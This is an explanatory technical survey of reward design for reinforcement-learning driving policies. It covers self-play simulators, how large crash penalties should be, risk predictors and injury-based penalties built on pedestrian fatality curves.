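Self-play replaces scripted and replayed traffic with copies of the learning policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator, GIGAFLOW, in which up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share each of 38,400 worlds. One small network controls every road user. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine. The researchers estimate the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 in total.

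Each road user earns reward for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and staying centred in its lane. It loses reward for running red lights and stop signs and for excessive acceleration or jerk. The weights on these terms vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously, others run lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each road user has access only to its own weights, so the policy has to handle all of these behaviours without being told which to expect from the others.

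Most of this driving is uneventful, which raises the same problem as averaging over ordinary frames in imitation learning. The researchers discard up to 80% of the steps, those with advantages closest to zero, because the policy learns little from steps that went as the critic predicted. This concentrates training on surprising steps without a separate danger score.

In simulation, the finished policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents on average, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. It crashed much more often on benchmarks built from recorded scenes, which it had never trained on. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios (1.3%) and 187 in 44,097 scenarios (0.4%) in Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings.

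Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and decided themselves who was at fault. They attribute nine of the nuPlan collisions to errors in the scene, such as a road user appearing inside the car, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles running red lights. On Waymax, 78 scenarios began with the car already touching something, and in 104 the benchmark's rule-driven traffic caused a crash that they judged unavoidable. They judged that the policy caused the other five Waymax collisions and could have avoided them. The collision rate on Waymax is thus 37 times higher if every crash counts than if only those five do.

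In self-play, copies of one policy can also adapt to each other and develop habits that people do not share. *TerraZero* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to add an imitation loss, which keeps the policy human-like but ties it to recorded behaviour. The other is to anchor the policy to a separate reference model. *TerraZero* also notes that GIGAFLOW trained only on synthetic maps.

### From a simulated teacher to a camera-based driver

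GIGAFLOW and CaRL both receive a clean list or map of the car's surroundings. DriveZero extends the result to camera input in two stages. It first uses reinforcement learning in scenes from nuPlan to train a teacher policy that receives every true position. It then trains a camera-based student to reproduce the teacher's paths.

The teacher drives for 110 steps, or 22 seconds, and its reward at each step is

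rₜ = gₜ + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆) / 110

unless it crashes or leaves the road. In that case it receives only a penalty, and the drive ends. The goal bonus g pays 0.5 once, on arrival. The six scores q run from 0 to 1 and cover lane-keeping, distance from the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because they multiply, five perfect scores and one of 0.2 give 0.2, whereas their average would be 0.87. A faultless drive earns 1.5 in total. One that is faultless for 11 seconds and then ends in a collision earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

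The penalty for a collision is −1, while the penalty for leaving the road has a base value of −2 and varies with speed. At that base value, a policy that must either hit a car or leave the road gets a smaller penalty for hitting the car.

The teacher trained in up to 196,608 worlds at once, half with replayed traffic and half with traffic that reacts by simple rules. Its collision score on nuPlan's 1,118 reactive scenarios was 98.57 out of 100, or about 16 crashes if a scenario with a crash scores zero. On NAVSIM, the teacher scored 99.8 for avoiding at-fault collisions and the camera-based student scored 99.0. Over 12,146 test scenes, that is roughly 24 collisions for the teacher and 121 for the student, about five times as many.

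The researchers also trained a smaller version of the student on three sets of paths, and the comparison shows where the student's advantage over imitation comes from.

| Paths the student learned from | No at-fault collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 98.76 | 91.99 | 93.92 |
| Teacher, same routes | 98.60 | 91.64 | 93.61 |
| Teacher, with alternative routes | 99.17 | 91.79 | 94.41 |

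Training the student on the teacher's paths instead of the human's made it slightly worse. It outperformed the human-trained version only when the teacher also demonstrated how to drive to other destinations from the same scene, which recordings cannot provide. The benefit on this test came from more varied examples, not from the teacher driving each recorded route better than the human.

A version of the student trained on extra simulated data scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8. It completed only 54.5% of its routes on average in HUGSIM, a closed-loop test with realistic reconstructed scenes that it had not trained on.

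Xiaomi's red-light experiments show how a benchmark can discourage the use of a safety term. Adding a red-light penalty to the teacher's reward cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03%. It also lowered the teacher's nuPlan score in all six tests, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan does not penalise running a red light. The main teacher's reward does not include this penalty.

Self-play made almost no difference on nuPlan either, where the average score was 93.11 with it and 93.01 without it. nuPlan's rule-driven cars do not respond as people do, so handling people well does little to raise the score. Xiaomi nevertheless chose the self-play version for a small fleet of real cars and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. *DriveZero* reports no crash rate for these cars.

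### Scoring the plans of large driving models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune large models already trained by imitation. In a common version, the model proposes several paths for one recorded scene, a simulator scores each of them, and the update favours the paths that score above the group's average, which replaces the critic. If four paths have PDM Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the average is 0.65. The advantages are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 for the three safe paths and −0.65 for the one that collides.

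Training this way takes far less computation than letting a large model drive for millions of kilometres. But each path starts from a recorded position and the model never continues from the end of its own plan, so it gets little practice recovering from mistakes.

It also passes on the benchmark's trade-offs. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the rule-based planner's progress has a PDM Score of (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.917. A plan with 90% progress scores 0.958 if it does not crash. A model that maximises the average score should therefore accept a collision risk of up to 4.3%, or about one scene in 23, for ten percentage points of progress.

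ReCogDrive, which joins a vision-language model to a path generator, has such a training stage. *DriveZero* reports a PDM Score of 90.8 for ReCogDrive and 83.4 for UniAD, which learned by imitation. Their collision scores are almost the same (97.9 and 97.8), but ReCogDrive is much better at staying on the road (97.3 against 91.9) and making progress (87.3 against 78.8). This pattern fits the trade-off in the formula, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute it to the reward.

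In closed-loop training, the model continues from its own plans. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* extends the company's open platform to support it.

### When hard braking looks like danger

A planner can learn to predict crashes and avoid them as it drives, instead of waiting for a crash to change the policy. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained such a predictor in CARLA. The researchers staged crashes for it to learn from by letting 13 partly trained policies drive, adding random errors to the controls, and sometimes making an expert policy brake too late. The resulting 22 million steps include about 30,600 collisions. At every step, the researchers also recorded what the expert policy would have done, which supplies the correction that an ordinary crash penalty leaves out.

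A predictor that learns from such records can draw the wrong conclusion about braking, because drivers brake hard mostly when they are already in danger. Suppose the records contain these cases:

| Situation | Driver's action | Cases | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ahead | Brakes hard | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Hazard ahead | Does not brake | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Clear road | Does not brake | 9,800 | 10 (0.1%) |

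When there is a hazard, braking halves the risk, which is roughly the ratio in SAFER's data. But over all situations, 10% of the cases with hard braking end in a crash, compared with 0.5% of the cases without. A predictor that relies on braking instead of the hazard would therefore rate hard braking as 20 times as dangerous as not braking hard, and a planner that used this predictor would avoid braking when it most needed to stop.

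Qu and colleagues counter this with an extra term in the predictor's loss. For each recorded sequence of controls they make a copy with more braking, and penalise the predictor if it rates the copy as riskier:

L_brake = max(0, predicted risk with more braking − predicted risk as driven)

averaged over time steps and types of event. If the predictor gives the original a 30% chance of a collision and the copy 45%, the loss is 0.15. If it gives the copy 20%, the loss is zero. The term can change only the risk predictor, not the model that imagines how the scene will develop. Otherwise training could satisfy it by making the imagined outcome of the original controls look worse.

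The rule that more braking never adds risk is only an approximation, since a car that brakes can be hit from behind. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, the other vehicles replay recorded movements and do not slow down for the car. The researchers switched the term off in MetaDrive while the planner kept learning from its own driving.

At each moment, the planner predicts the next 1.6 seconds for 135 candidate control sequences in each of two rounds. It scores each sequence by its expected reward minus 50 times the predicted collision probability, averaged over the 1.6 seconds. The table shows the effects of this risk penalty and the later training stages over 228 drives on CARLA routes.

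| Planner | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Drives that ended with the car stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk penalty | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7.0 |
| With risk penalty | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8 |
| And further training on its own driving | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| And more staged pedestrian encounters | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11.0 |

The risk penalty cut pedestrian collisions by more than a third. The car also got stuck less often, so the reduction did not come from the car staying still. The fall in vehicle collisions at that stage is within the variation between test runs. These results measure the risk penalty as a whole and do not isolate the braking term.

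A separate risk predictor may not be necessary. The researchers also trained DreamerV3, an established reinforcement-learning method that learns inside its own model of the world, on the same staged crashes. It had 1.1 pedestrian collisions per 100 kilometres, compared with 5.5 for SAFER, and a similar rate of vehicle collisions (17.1, compared with 16.0 for SAFER).

SAFER's predictor was also much better at recognising other drivers' crashes than its own. On recorded collisions from its training data, it gave a crash probability above 50% in at least 95% of cases during the final second, and it raised no false alarms on 4,500 safe moments. The finished planner hit 47 vehicles and 20 pedestrians in its test drives. The predicted probability passed 50% during the last 1.6 seconds in only about three of those 67 collisions.

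Much of this happens because the planner discards every candidate that looks dangerous, so the crashes that remain are mostly those the predictor missed. Qu and colleagues prove more generally that even if a model's scores are right on average for every candidate, the candidate with the best score tends to be overrated.

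## How large a crash penalty should be

A reward function that adds points for progress and subtracts points for crashes determines how much progress offsets a crash. If a policy earns 100 points per kilometre and loses 50 for a crash, 500 metres of driving offsets one crash, whether or not the designer intended that. Multiplying both numbers by ten doesn't change which policy scores best, because that depends only on their ratio.

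The size of a crash penalty alone is a poor guide to how strongly it discourages crashes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the reward of CIRL, a 2018 CARLA policy that lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. Ten times a second, CIRL also earned points equal to its speed in km/h, so at 60 km/h it regained the 100 points in less than 0.2 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues likewise find hand-set penalties hard to interpret because their effect depends on the other terms in the reward.

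The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 500 points per collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal, plus 50 times the progress made. The crash penalty is twice the reward for a whole trip if progress is a fraction of the route, but equals the reward for 10 metres of driving if progress is in metres.

### Comparing a drive with a parked car

Knox and colleagues propose a test that converts the exchange rate into a crash rate. It uses three outcomes: the car stays parked, it arrives, or it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, so staying parked should score higher than crashing halfway. The test then considers a gamble in which the car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, and solves for the p at which the gamble scores the same as staying parked:

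G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the total reward for an outcome, without discounting. At this indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash and drives half of another before crashing, so

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a 1 km trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, a parked car earns nothing, and a crash costs C. Crashing halfway scores 50 − C, which gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100 and

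distance per crash = C/100 km

With C = 100, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once per kilometre. With C = 1,000, the threshold is one crash per 10 km. With C below 50, driving scores higher even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers have crashes that the police record. Their figures imply roughly one crash per 75,000 km for drivers aged 16–17, the age group that crashes most, and roughly one per 2,000 km for drunk drivers of that age, whose risk they put at 37 times as high. The penalty would have to be 200,000 points to match the drunk teenagers' crash rate and 7.5 million to match the sober teenagers' rate. Police records leave out many minor bumps that a simulator would count, so the penalty needed to match people's full crash rate would be smaller. If people had ten times as many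 crashes as the police record, matching the sober teenagers' rate would still take 750,000 points.

### What the test found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the rewards in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the score for crashing halfway through a trip with the score for staying parked. Crashing scored higher in seven of those nine, including CIRL's reward and the original CARLA reward from 2017. The CARLA reward gave one point per metre and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, equal to the reward for driving 0.02 millimetres.

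The two rewards that passed this first check came from a 2018 policy for crossing intersections and from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrive | Distance per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | None: a crash beats parking |
| CIRL (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | None: a crash beats parking |
| Intersection crossing (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
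| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 km |

The crash score for LeTS-Drive follows from its reward formula. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but their final result is consistent with −2,342.

None of the nine rewards required a policy to drive more safely than a drunk 16–17-year-old. LeTS-Drive's was the strictest, but a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still score higher under it by driving than by staying parked. One of the seven rewards that failed the first check was for a racing game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.

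The distances depend on assumptions about trip length and time limits. LeTS-Drive subtracts a point per second, so a parked car loses 120 points by the two-minute limit. Halving the limit would raise the distance per crash from 1.02 to 3.2 km with the same crash penalty.

A reward can pass the first check without being strict. Suppose the policy in the 100-point example earned its points only on arrival. Crashing halfway would then score −C, which is below zero for any penalty, so even a one-point penalty would pass. But the distance per crash would be C/100 + 0.5 km, so that penalty would still favour driving at one crash every 510 metres.

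Penalties may be so low because of how researchers choose them. Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy learned to drive satisfactorily. This process favours penalties that make learning easy.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey on newer rewards, but their published formulas allow the same calculation. In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) trained a simulated truck with a basic reward that gave up to one point per decision for speed and subtracted 10 for a crash. At one decision a second and a top speed of 25 m/s, the crash penalty cancels the reward for 250 metres of driving at top speed. On the 2.2 km test road, a truck that drives at top speed and crashes halfway scores about 34, compared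 with 0 for staying parked.

### A large penalty can stop a beginner from moving

The main objection to a crash penalty large enough to require human-level safety is that the policy may learn not to drive. The formula C/100 km also gives the distance a policy must cover between crashes before moving scores better than standing still. With a penalty of 7.5 million points, that distance is 75,000 km. An untrained policy crashes within metres, so it improves its score by moving less, and then it gets little practice at driving.

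*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes how the critic's estimates can become too pessimistic if penalties are much more common than arrivals early in training. Training then makes actions such as accelerating less likely. The estimates cannot become too pessimistic in this way if a crash has no separate penalty and only prevents the policy from reaching its goal.

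*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case in CARLA in which the reward was −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. The trained policy averaged 0.45 km/h and covered about 1.5 metres per test route. A smaller penalty would not have helped, since the reward gave the policy nothing to gain by driving.

A very large penalty also makes training noisy. Suppose a policy crashes once every 75,000 km and each update uses 1,000 km of driving. On average, 74 out of 75 updates contain no crash. In the other, the policy loses 7.5 million points for the crash and earns 100,000 for progress.

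However, a larger penalty does not always stop a policy from learning. In an obstacle-avoidance task described in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 cut collisions from 6.5% to 1.0%. The benefit varied between training runs, and most policies learned to avoid contact without leaving a margin. Only 3 of 10 policies kept more than 20 millimetres of clearance, and only 2 of 10 still succeeded safely more than half the time at the largest radius tested. With a reward that also used distance from the obstacle, all 30 policies met both thresholds.

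### Raising the penalty as driving improves

Knox and colleagues answer the objection by separating the final reward from the one used early in training. Designers first choose a penalty that reflects the risk they would accept on a real road. Training starts with a smaller penalty, which increases to the chosen value as the policy improves. A policy that already drives well, perhaps because it was trained by imitation, can start with a higher penalty. GIGAFLOW's self-play policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents in its own simulator. At that rate, driving there would score higher than parking even if the penalty were 40 times the one needed to match a sober teenager.

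*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a schedule of this kind. As training progress ρ goes from 0 to 1, it multiplies two parts of the reward:

collision penalty × [1 + (λ − 1)ρ]  
progress reward × (1 − ρ)

If λ is 5, the collision penalty has tripled and the progress reward has halved by the midpoint, so a crash cancels the reward for six times as much progress as at the start. By the end, the progress reward is zero and the policy's positive reward comes mainly from reaching its goal.

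In *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a collision instead deducts half the reward earned so far in the drive, up to 20 points. A policy that has earned 4 points loses 2, and one that has earned 60 loses 20. This keeps the penalty small early in training, but one collision can never bring the total below zero, so a drive with a crash always scores at least as high as staying parked. The cap is also only a fifth of the 100 points for arriving.

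A training schedule can also shrink the crash penalty relative to other rewards. *CORAL* (2026) multiplies its arrival bonus by 1 + 0.4k at training stage k, which raises the bonus by 29% between stages 1 and 2. Its formula has no matching increase for the crash penalty.

Another option is to train one policy on a range of crash penalties. Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draws a collision weight C at random between 0 and 1 and sets the penalty for hitting a vehicle at C(1 + 0.1v), where v is speed in m/s. The reward for each waypoint is 0.25. At 10 m/s, the crash penalty equals the reward for eight waypoints if C is 1 and is less than the reward for one if C is 0.1. A collision ends the drive only if C is at least 0.5, so below that value the car can also keep collecting reward after a crash.

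### Why CaRL's policy can drive well with a penalty of one point

CaRL's reward gives 100 points for completing a route and subtracts 1 for a collision. It fails this test, which Jaeger and colleagues did not apply. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes after only 10 metres scores the same as a parked one.

The crash penalty was kept small so that a policy early in training would not lose points for starting to drive. A policy that crashes after 50 metres of a 1 km route earns 5 points for the distance and loses 1 for the crash, so it ends with 4. With a penalty of 100, it would end with −95.

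The reward can still train a good driver, because training mostly compares different ways of driving rather than comparing driving with parking, as the test does. A policy that crashes also still loses the points for the rest of the route.

Discounting future reward during training reduces what a policy loses when a crash ends the drive. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second with γ at 0.99. Waiting one second at a junction multiplies the value of the rest of the drive by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If a crash only forfeits the rest of the drive, pulling out at once scores higher than waiting one second and then starting with no risk, as long as the crash risk of pulling out at once is below about 10%. A larger crash penalty would lower that threshold. Knox and colleagues' test leaves out discounting, so it does not capture this trade-off.

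In CARLA, CaRL's policy collided with vehicles about a seventh as often as the original Roach policy (0.36 against 2.42) and rarely hit pedestrians (0.01 against 0.45). It still had a vehicle collision every few kilometres. Comparing this with human crash rates would be unfair, because each 1–2 km test route contains 5 to 21 staged dangerous situations, and CARLA counts a collision against the policy even when another car runs into it from behind.

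Failing the test matters most when there is no safe way to continue. A person may refuse to drive in a severe storm, but halfway along a route, CaRL's reward favours carrying on unless the chance of crashing before earning any more points exceeds about 98% (50/51). The reward can train a policy to drive skilfully, but it gives the policy almost no incentive to refuse a dangerous trip.

### When hitting a pedestrian costs nothing

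Huang and colleagues removed the crash penalty in one experiment. They deducted no points for hitting a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or vehicle. Of these collisions, only those with a vehicle ended the drive.

The experiment compared three rewards. ChatScene-PPO's reward favours smooth driving. VLM-RL's reward compares an overhead view of the scene with fixed descriptions of a clear road and a car accident. DriveVLM-RL's reward adds a vision-language model that describes dangers involving people near the car, and it lowers the target speed when the scene looks risky. The percentages in the table come from the end of training, and all figures are averages over three runs.

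| Reward | Drives with a vehicle collision (%) | Drives that hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist (%) | Such hits during all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 81 | 33 | 556 |
| VLM-RL | 17 | 34 | 608 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23 | 27 | 476 |

All three policies kept hitting people. Huang and colleagues conclude that DriveVLM-RL is decisively better at avoiding them, but its total number of hits varied widely between runs (standard deviation 176). Its drives at the end of training were also shorter than ChatScene-PPO's (865 metres against 1,390), so it had less opportunity to hit anyone. The researchers did not count hits on people separately in the version with a penalty, so the experiment cannot show how many a penalty would have prevented.

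On the test routes, removing the penalty made little difference to DriveVLM-RL. It completed about 15 of 30 drives without the penalty and 17 with it, and had about six collisions in each case. Training still discouraged crashes in other ways, because the reward was lower for driving fast near danger and a vehicle collision ended the drive. A reward with no explicit crash penalty can therefore still discourage crashes, but how strongly it does so is harder to see and may differ between hitting a car and hitting a cyclist.

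### Pricing crashes in money

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so that designers can add the parts without inventing weights. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so cutting one person's risk of death by one in a million is worth $11.60.

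Most crashes kill nobody, so the price of an average crash should also include the costs of injuries and repairs. *Optimal Model Selection in RDD and Related Settings Using Placebo Zones* (2022) includes a cost-benefit analysis of rules for new Australian drivers. It puts the average social cost at $4,004 for a crash without injury, $144,172 for one with an injury and $7.37 million for one with a death, in Australian dollars. Weighting these by the crash rates in the analysis gives an average of about $114,000 per crash.

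If a kilometre of driving is worth one dollar, driving is worthwhile at that price only if there is less than one crash per 114,000 km. On the earlier scale of 100 points per kilometre, the penalty would be 11.4 million points. The penalty based on the crash rate of sober 16–17-year-olds was 7.5 million, so two very different methods give penalties of similar size, both far above those in the published rewards.

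The size of a crash penalty depends on whose costs it includes. Pathare and colleagues' second reward from 2024 was in euros, with revenue of €2.78 for the 2.2 km trip and crash penalties based on average incident costs. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) instead uses the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays. If that part were €1,000 and revenue stayed at €1.26 per kilometre, driving would be profitable as long as the truck crashed less than once per 800 km. A reward can therefore reflect the owner's costs accurately but omit most of the harm to other people.

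Money prices can also be hard to train on. In the 2026 paper, policies learned stable behaviour from simpler safety rewards, but balancing safety, energy and time was difficult without careful adjustment of the weights. Once designers add such weights, the reward no longer reflects the original prices. The paper's method trains one policy for many weightings, and the operator chooses among them later. Moving from equal weights to 0.2 for safety and 0.4 each for energy and driver time halves the price of a crash relative to the driver's time.

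Penalties without a real unit are harder to check. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a Google patent in which a car decides whether to change lanes to see past a truck. An example table assigns a penalty of 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle and 50 to disrupting a planned turn. If the chance of being hit is 0.01%, the expected penalty is 2, and the penalty for disrupting the turn is 25 times as large. With these values, the car should accept up to a 1 in 400 chance of being hit to avoid disrupting one turn.

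A single price per crash also hides large differences in harm. In the Australian figures, about 42% of crashes injure or kill someone, and those crashes account for 98% of the total cost.

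## Counting injuries instead of collisions

A reward can reflect differences in harm if the penalty for each crash depends on an estimate of how badly it would hurt people, rather than being the same for every crash. The estimate depends on the parties' relative speed, their masses, the angle of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle or on foot.

### From a crash to the chance of an injury

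For a pedestrian, the main input is impact speed, the car's speed when it hits them. For people in a vehicle it is delta-v, the change in their own vehicle's velocity during the crash. If two vehicles move together after the impact, conservation of momentum gives the delta-v of vehicle A:

Δv_A = closing speed × m_B / (m_A + m_B)

Suppose a 1,000 kg car and a 2,000 kg SUV collide head-on, each at 36 km/h. The closing speed is 72 km/h, so the car's delta-v is 48 km/h and the SUV's is 24 km/h. A rule of thumb that Hans Joksch published in 1993 puts an occupant's chance of dying at (Δv/71)⁴, with Δv in miles per hour. This gives 3.1% in the car and 0.2% in the SUV, since doubling the delta-v multiplies the risk by 16.

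Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a curve that also depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of an injury of level 3 or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale on which 1 is minor and 5 is life-threatening. The formula was fitted to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reuse it to train a policy, with c₀ = 4.457, c₁ = 0.177, and c_area = 0.244 for a side impact or −0.431 for a rear impact. At a delta-v of 10 m/s, these values give an 8.0% chance of such an injury in a side impact and 4.2% in a rear impact.

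### The pedestrian fatality curve

A widely used curve for pedestrians comes from Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, who analysed German crashes from 1999 to 2007:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v))

P is the probability that the pedestrian dies, and v is the impact speed in km/h. The curve gives 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8.3% at 50 km/h and 35% at 70 km/h.

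Suppose one plan has a 30% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h and another has a 10% chance of hitting one at 50 km/h. Counting collisions makes the slower plan three times as bad. But the slower plan has a 0.44% chance of killing the pedestrian, against 0.83% for the faster plan, so counting deaths makes the faster plan nearly twice as bad. A collision at 30 km/h would have to be 5.6 times as likely as one at 50 km/h for the expected deaths to be equal.

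Other curves give very different risks. *Logistic regression analysis of pedestrian casualty risk in passenger vehicle collisions*, based on 104 Chinese cases, puts the risk of death at 26% at 50 km/h and 82% at 70 km/h. The AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, estimated that the risk of severe injury, rather than death, reaches 50% at 31 mph (about 50 km/h). The table applies all three curves to the two plans. The American value at 30 km/h is interpolated, and the Chinese one extends the published curve to a lower speed.

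| Curve | Risk at 30 km/h (%) | Risk at 50 km/h (%) | Expected harm, 30% chance at 30 km/h (%) | Expected harm, 10% chance at 50 km/h (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, deaths | 1.5 | 8.3 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Chinese, deaths | 2.6 | 26 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| American, severe injuries | 14 | 50 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The faster plan is worse on every curve, though only slightly on the American one. If the chance of the slow collision rose to 40%, the slower plan would be worse for severe injuries but still better for deaths. The choice of which injuries to count can therefore change which plan a policy learns to select.

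Some of the differences between curves come from how researchers collected the crash data. Police records miss many mild injuries. If cars hit 100 pedestrians at 50 km/h and 8 die, but the records include every death and only half of the survivors, the risk of death appears to be 8 out of 54, or 15%, rather than 8%. Rosén, Stigson and Sander, in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, found that every study from before 2000 overestimated the risk because its data was biased towards severe injuries. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) corrects French data from 2011 for this under-reporting. It also fits the risk to the square of the impact speed, which matches the energy of the crash better than speed itself.

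Errors in impact speeds also matter, because investigators usually have to reconstruct these speeds from evidence at the scene. Rosén and Sander (2012), in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, found that random errors flatten the risk curve, though small errors have fairly little effect. A reward based on a flattened curve gives a policy too little credit for slowing down before an impact.

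A curve also covers only the people and vehicles in its data. The German curve is based on adults hit by ordinary cars, excluding pickups, vans and SUVs, so applying it to a child in front of an SUV is extrapolation. Curves for vehicle occupants also have limits. In *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*, Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) plot American curves for rear-end crashes and warn that, above a delta-v of 85 km/h, the curve for any injury becomes inconsistent with those for more severe injuries.

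### A fixed penalty against an injury-based one

Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, compared the two kinds of crash penalty directly. They trained two policies in CARLA to brake and steer in the last moments before a likely crash. One received a penalty of 1 for each person involved in a collision:

R₁ = −(pedestrians + occupants)

The other received a penalty based on the German pedestrian curve and Joksch's rule:

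R₂ = −(pedestrians × P(v) + occupants × (Δv/71)⁴)

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and can hit either a pedestrian or a stationary car of its own mass with two people inside. If we count only the people it hits, R₁ is −1 for the pedestrian and −2 for the stationary car, so we expect the first policy to hit the pedestrian. R₂ is about −0.083 for the pedestrian and about −0.005 for the stationary car, whose delta-v is only 25 km/h, so we expect the second policy to hit the stationary car.

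Neither reward includes progress, so there is no need to weigh crashes against it. The policies received the car's speed and a small image with every pixel labelled as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. One network compressed the image, and another predicted what would come next. In training, the car travelled at up to 30 m/s and was between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds from a collision, with up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians nearby. The other road users could not take evasive action.

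Porav and Newman then ran the same test scenarios with both policies and with a baseline that only braked in a straight line. They scored all three with the curves in R₂. The table gives the average risk in per cent. They call this the risk of severe injury, although both curves estimate the risk of death.

| Time to collision and speed | Pedestrians: braking only | Pedestrians: fixed penalty | Pedestrians: injury penalty | Occupants: braking only | Occupants: fixed penalty | Occupants: injury penalty |
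|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 10 m/s | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | 5.40 | 2.46 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | 6.08 | 2.86 | 3.49 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 s, 10 m/s | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 s, 30 m/s | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 s, 10 m/s | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
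| 1.0 s, 20 m/s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 s, 30 m/s | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 1.5 seconds, both trained policies had a risk of zero at all three speeds. Across all 24 comparisons, including these, the injury penalty did better than the fixed penalty in eight and worse in two, and the rest were ties or differed by no more than 0.001 percentage points. The injury penalty never did worse than simply braking, but the fixed penalty sometimes did, as with occupants at 20 m/s.

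For pedestrians, most of the benefit came from learning to steer as well as brake. With every combination of time and speed weighted equally, the fixed penalty cut pedestrian risk by 52% compared with braking alone, and the injury penalty cut it by 59%. The choice of penalty mattered much more for occupants, whose risk fell by 30% with the fixed penalty and 76% with the injury penalty.

The injury penalty did worse in two results, both at 0.5 seconds and 30 m/s. The car is then 15 metres from the collision, and even full braking leaves an impact speed of about 89 km/h, at which the pedestrian curve gives a 75% risk of death. The two penalties are therefore nearly the same for pedestrians, and there is little reason to expect the injury penalty to do better. At that level of risk, 3.49% and 2.86% correspond to roughly five and four pedestrians hit per hundred test drives, a difference that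 could easily be chance.

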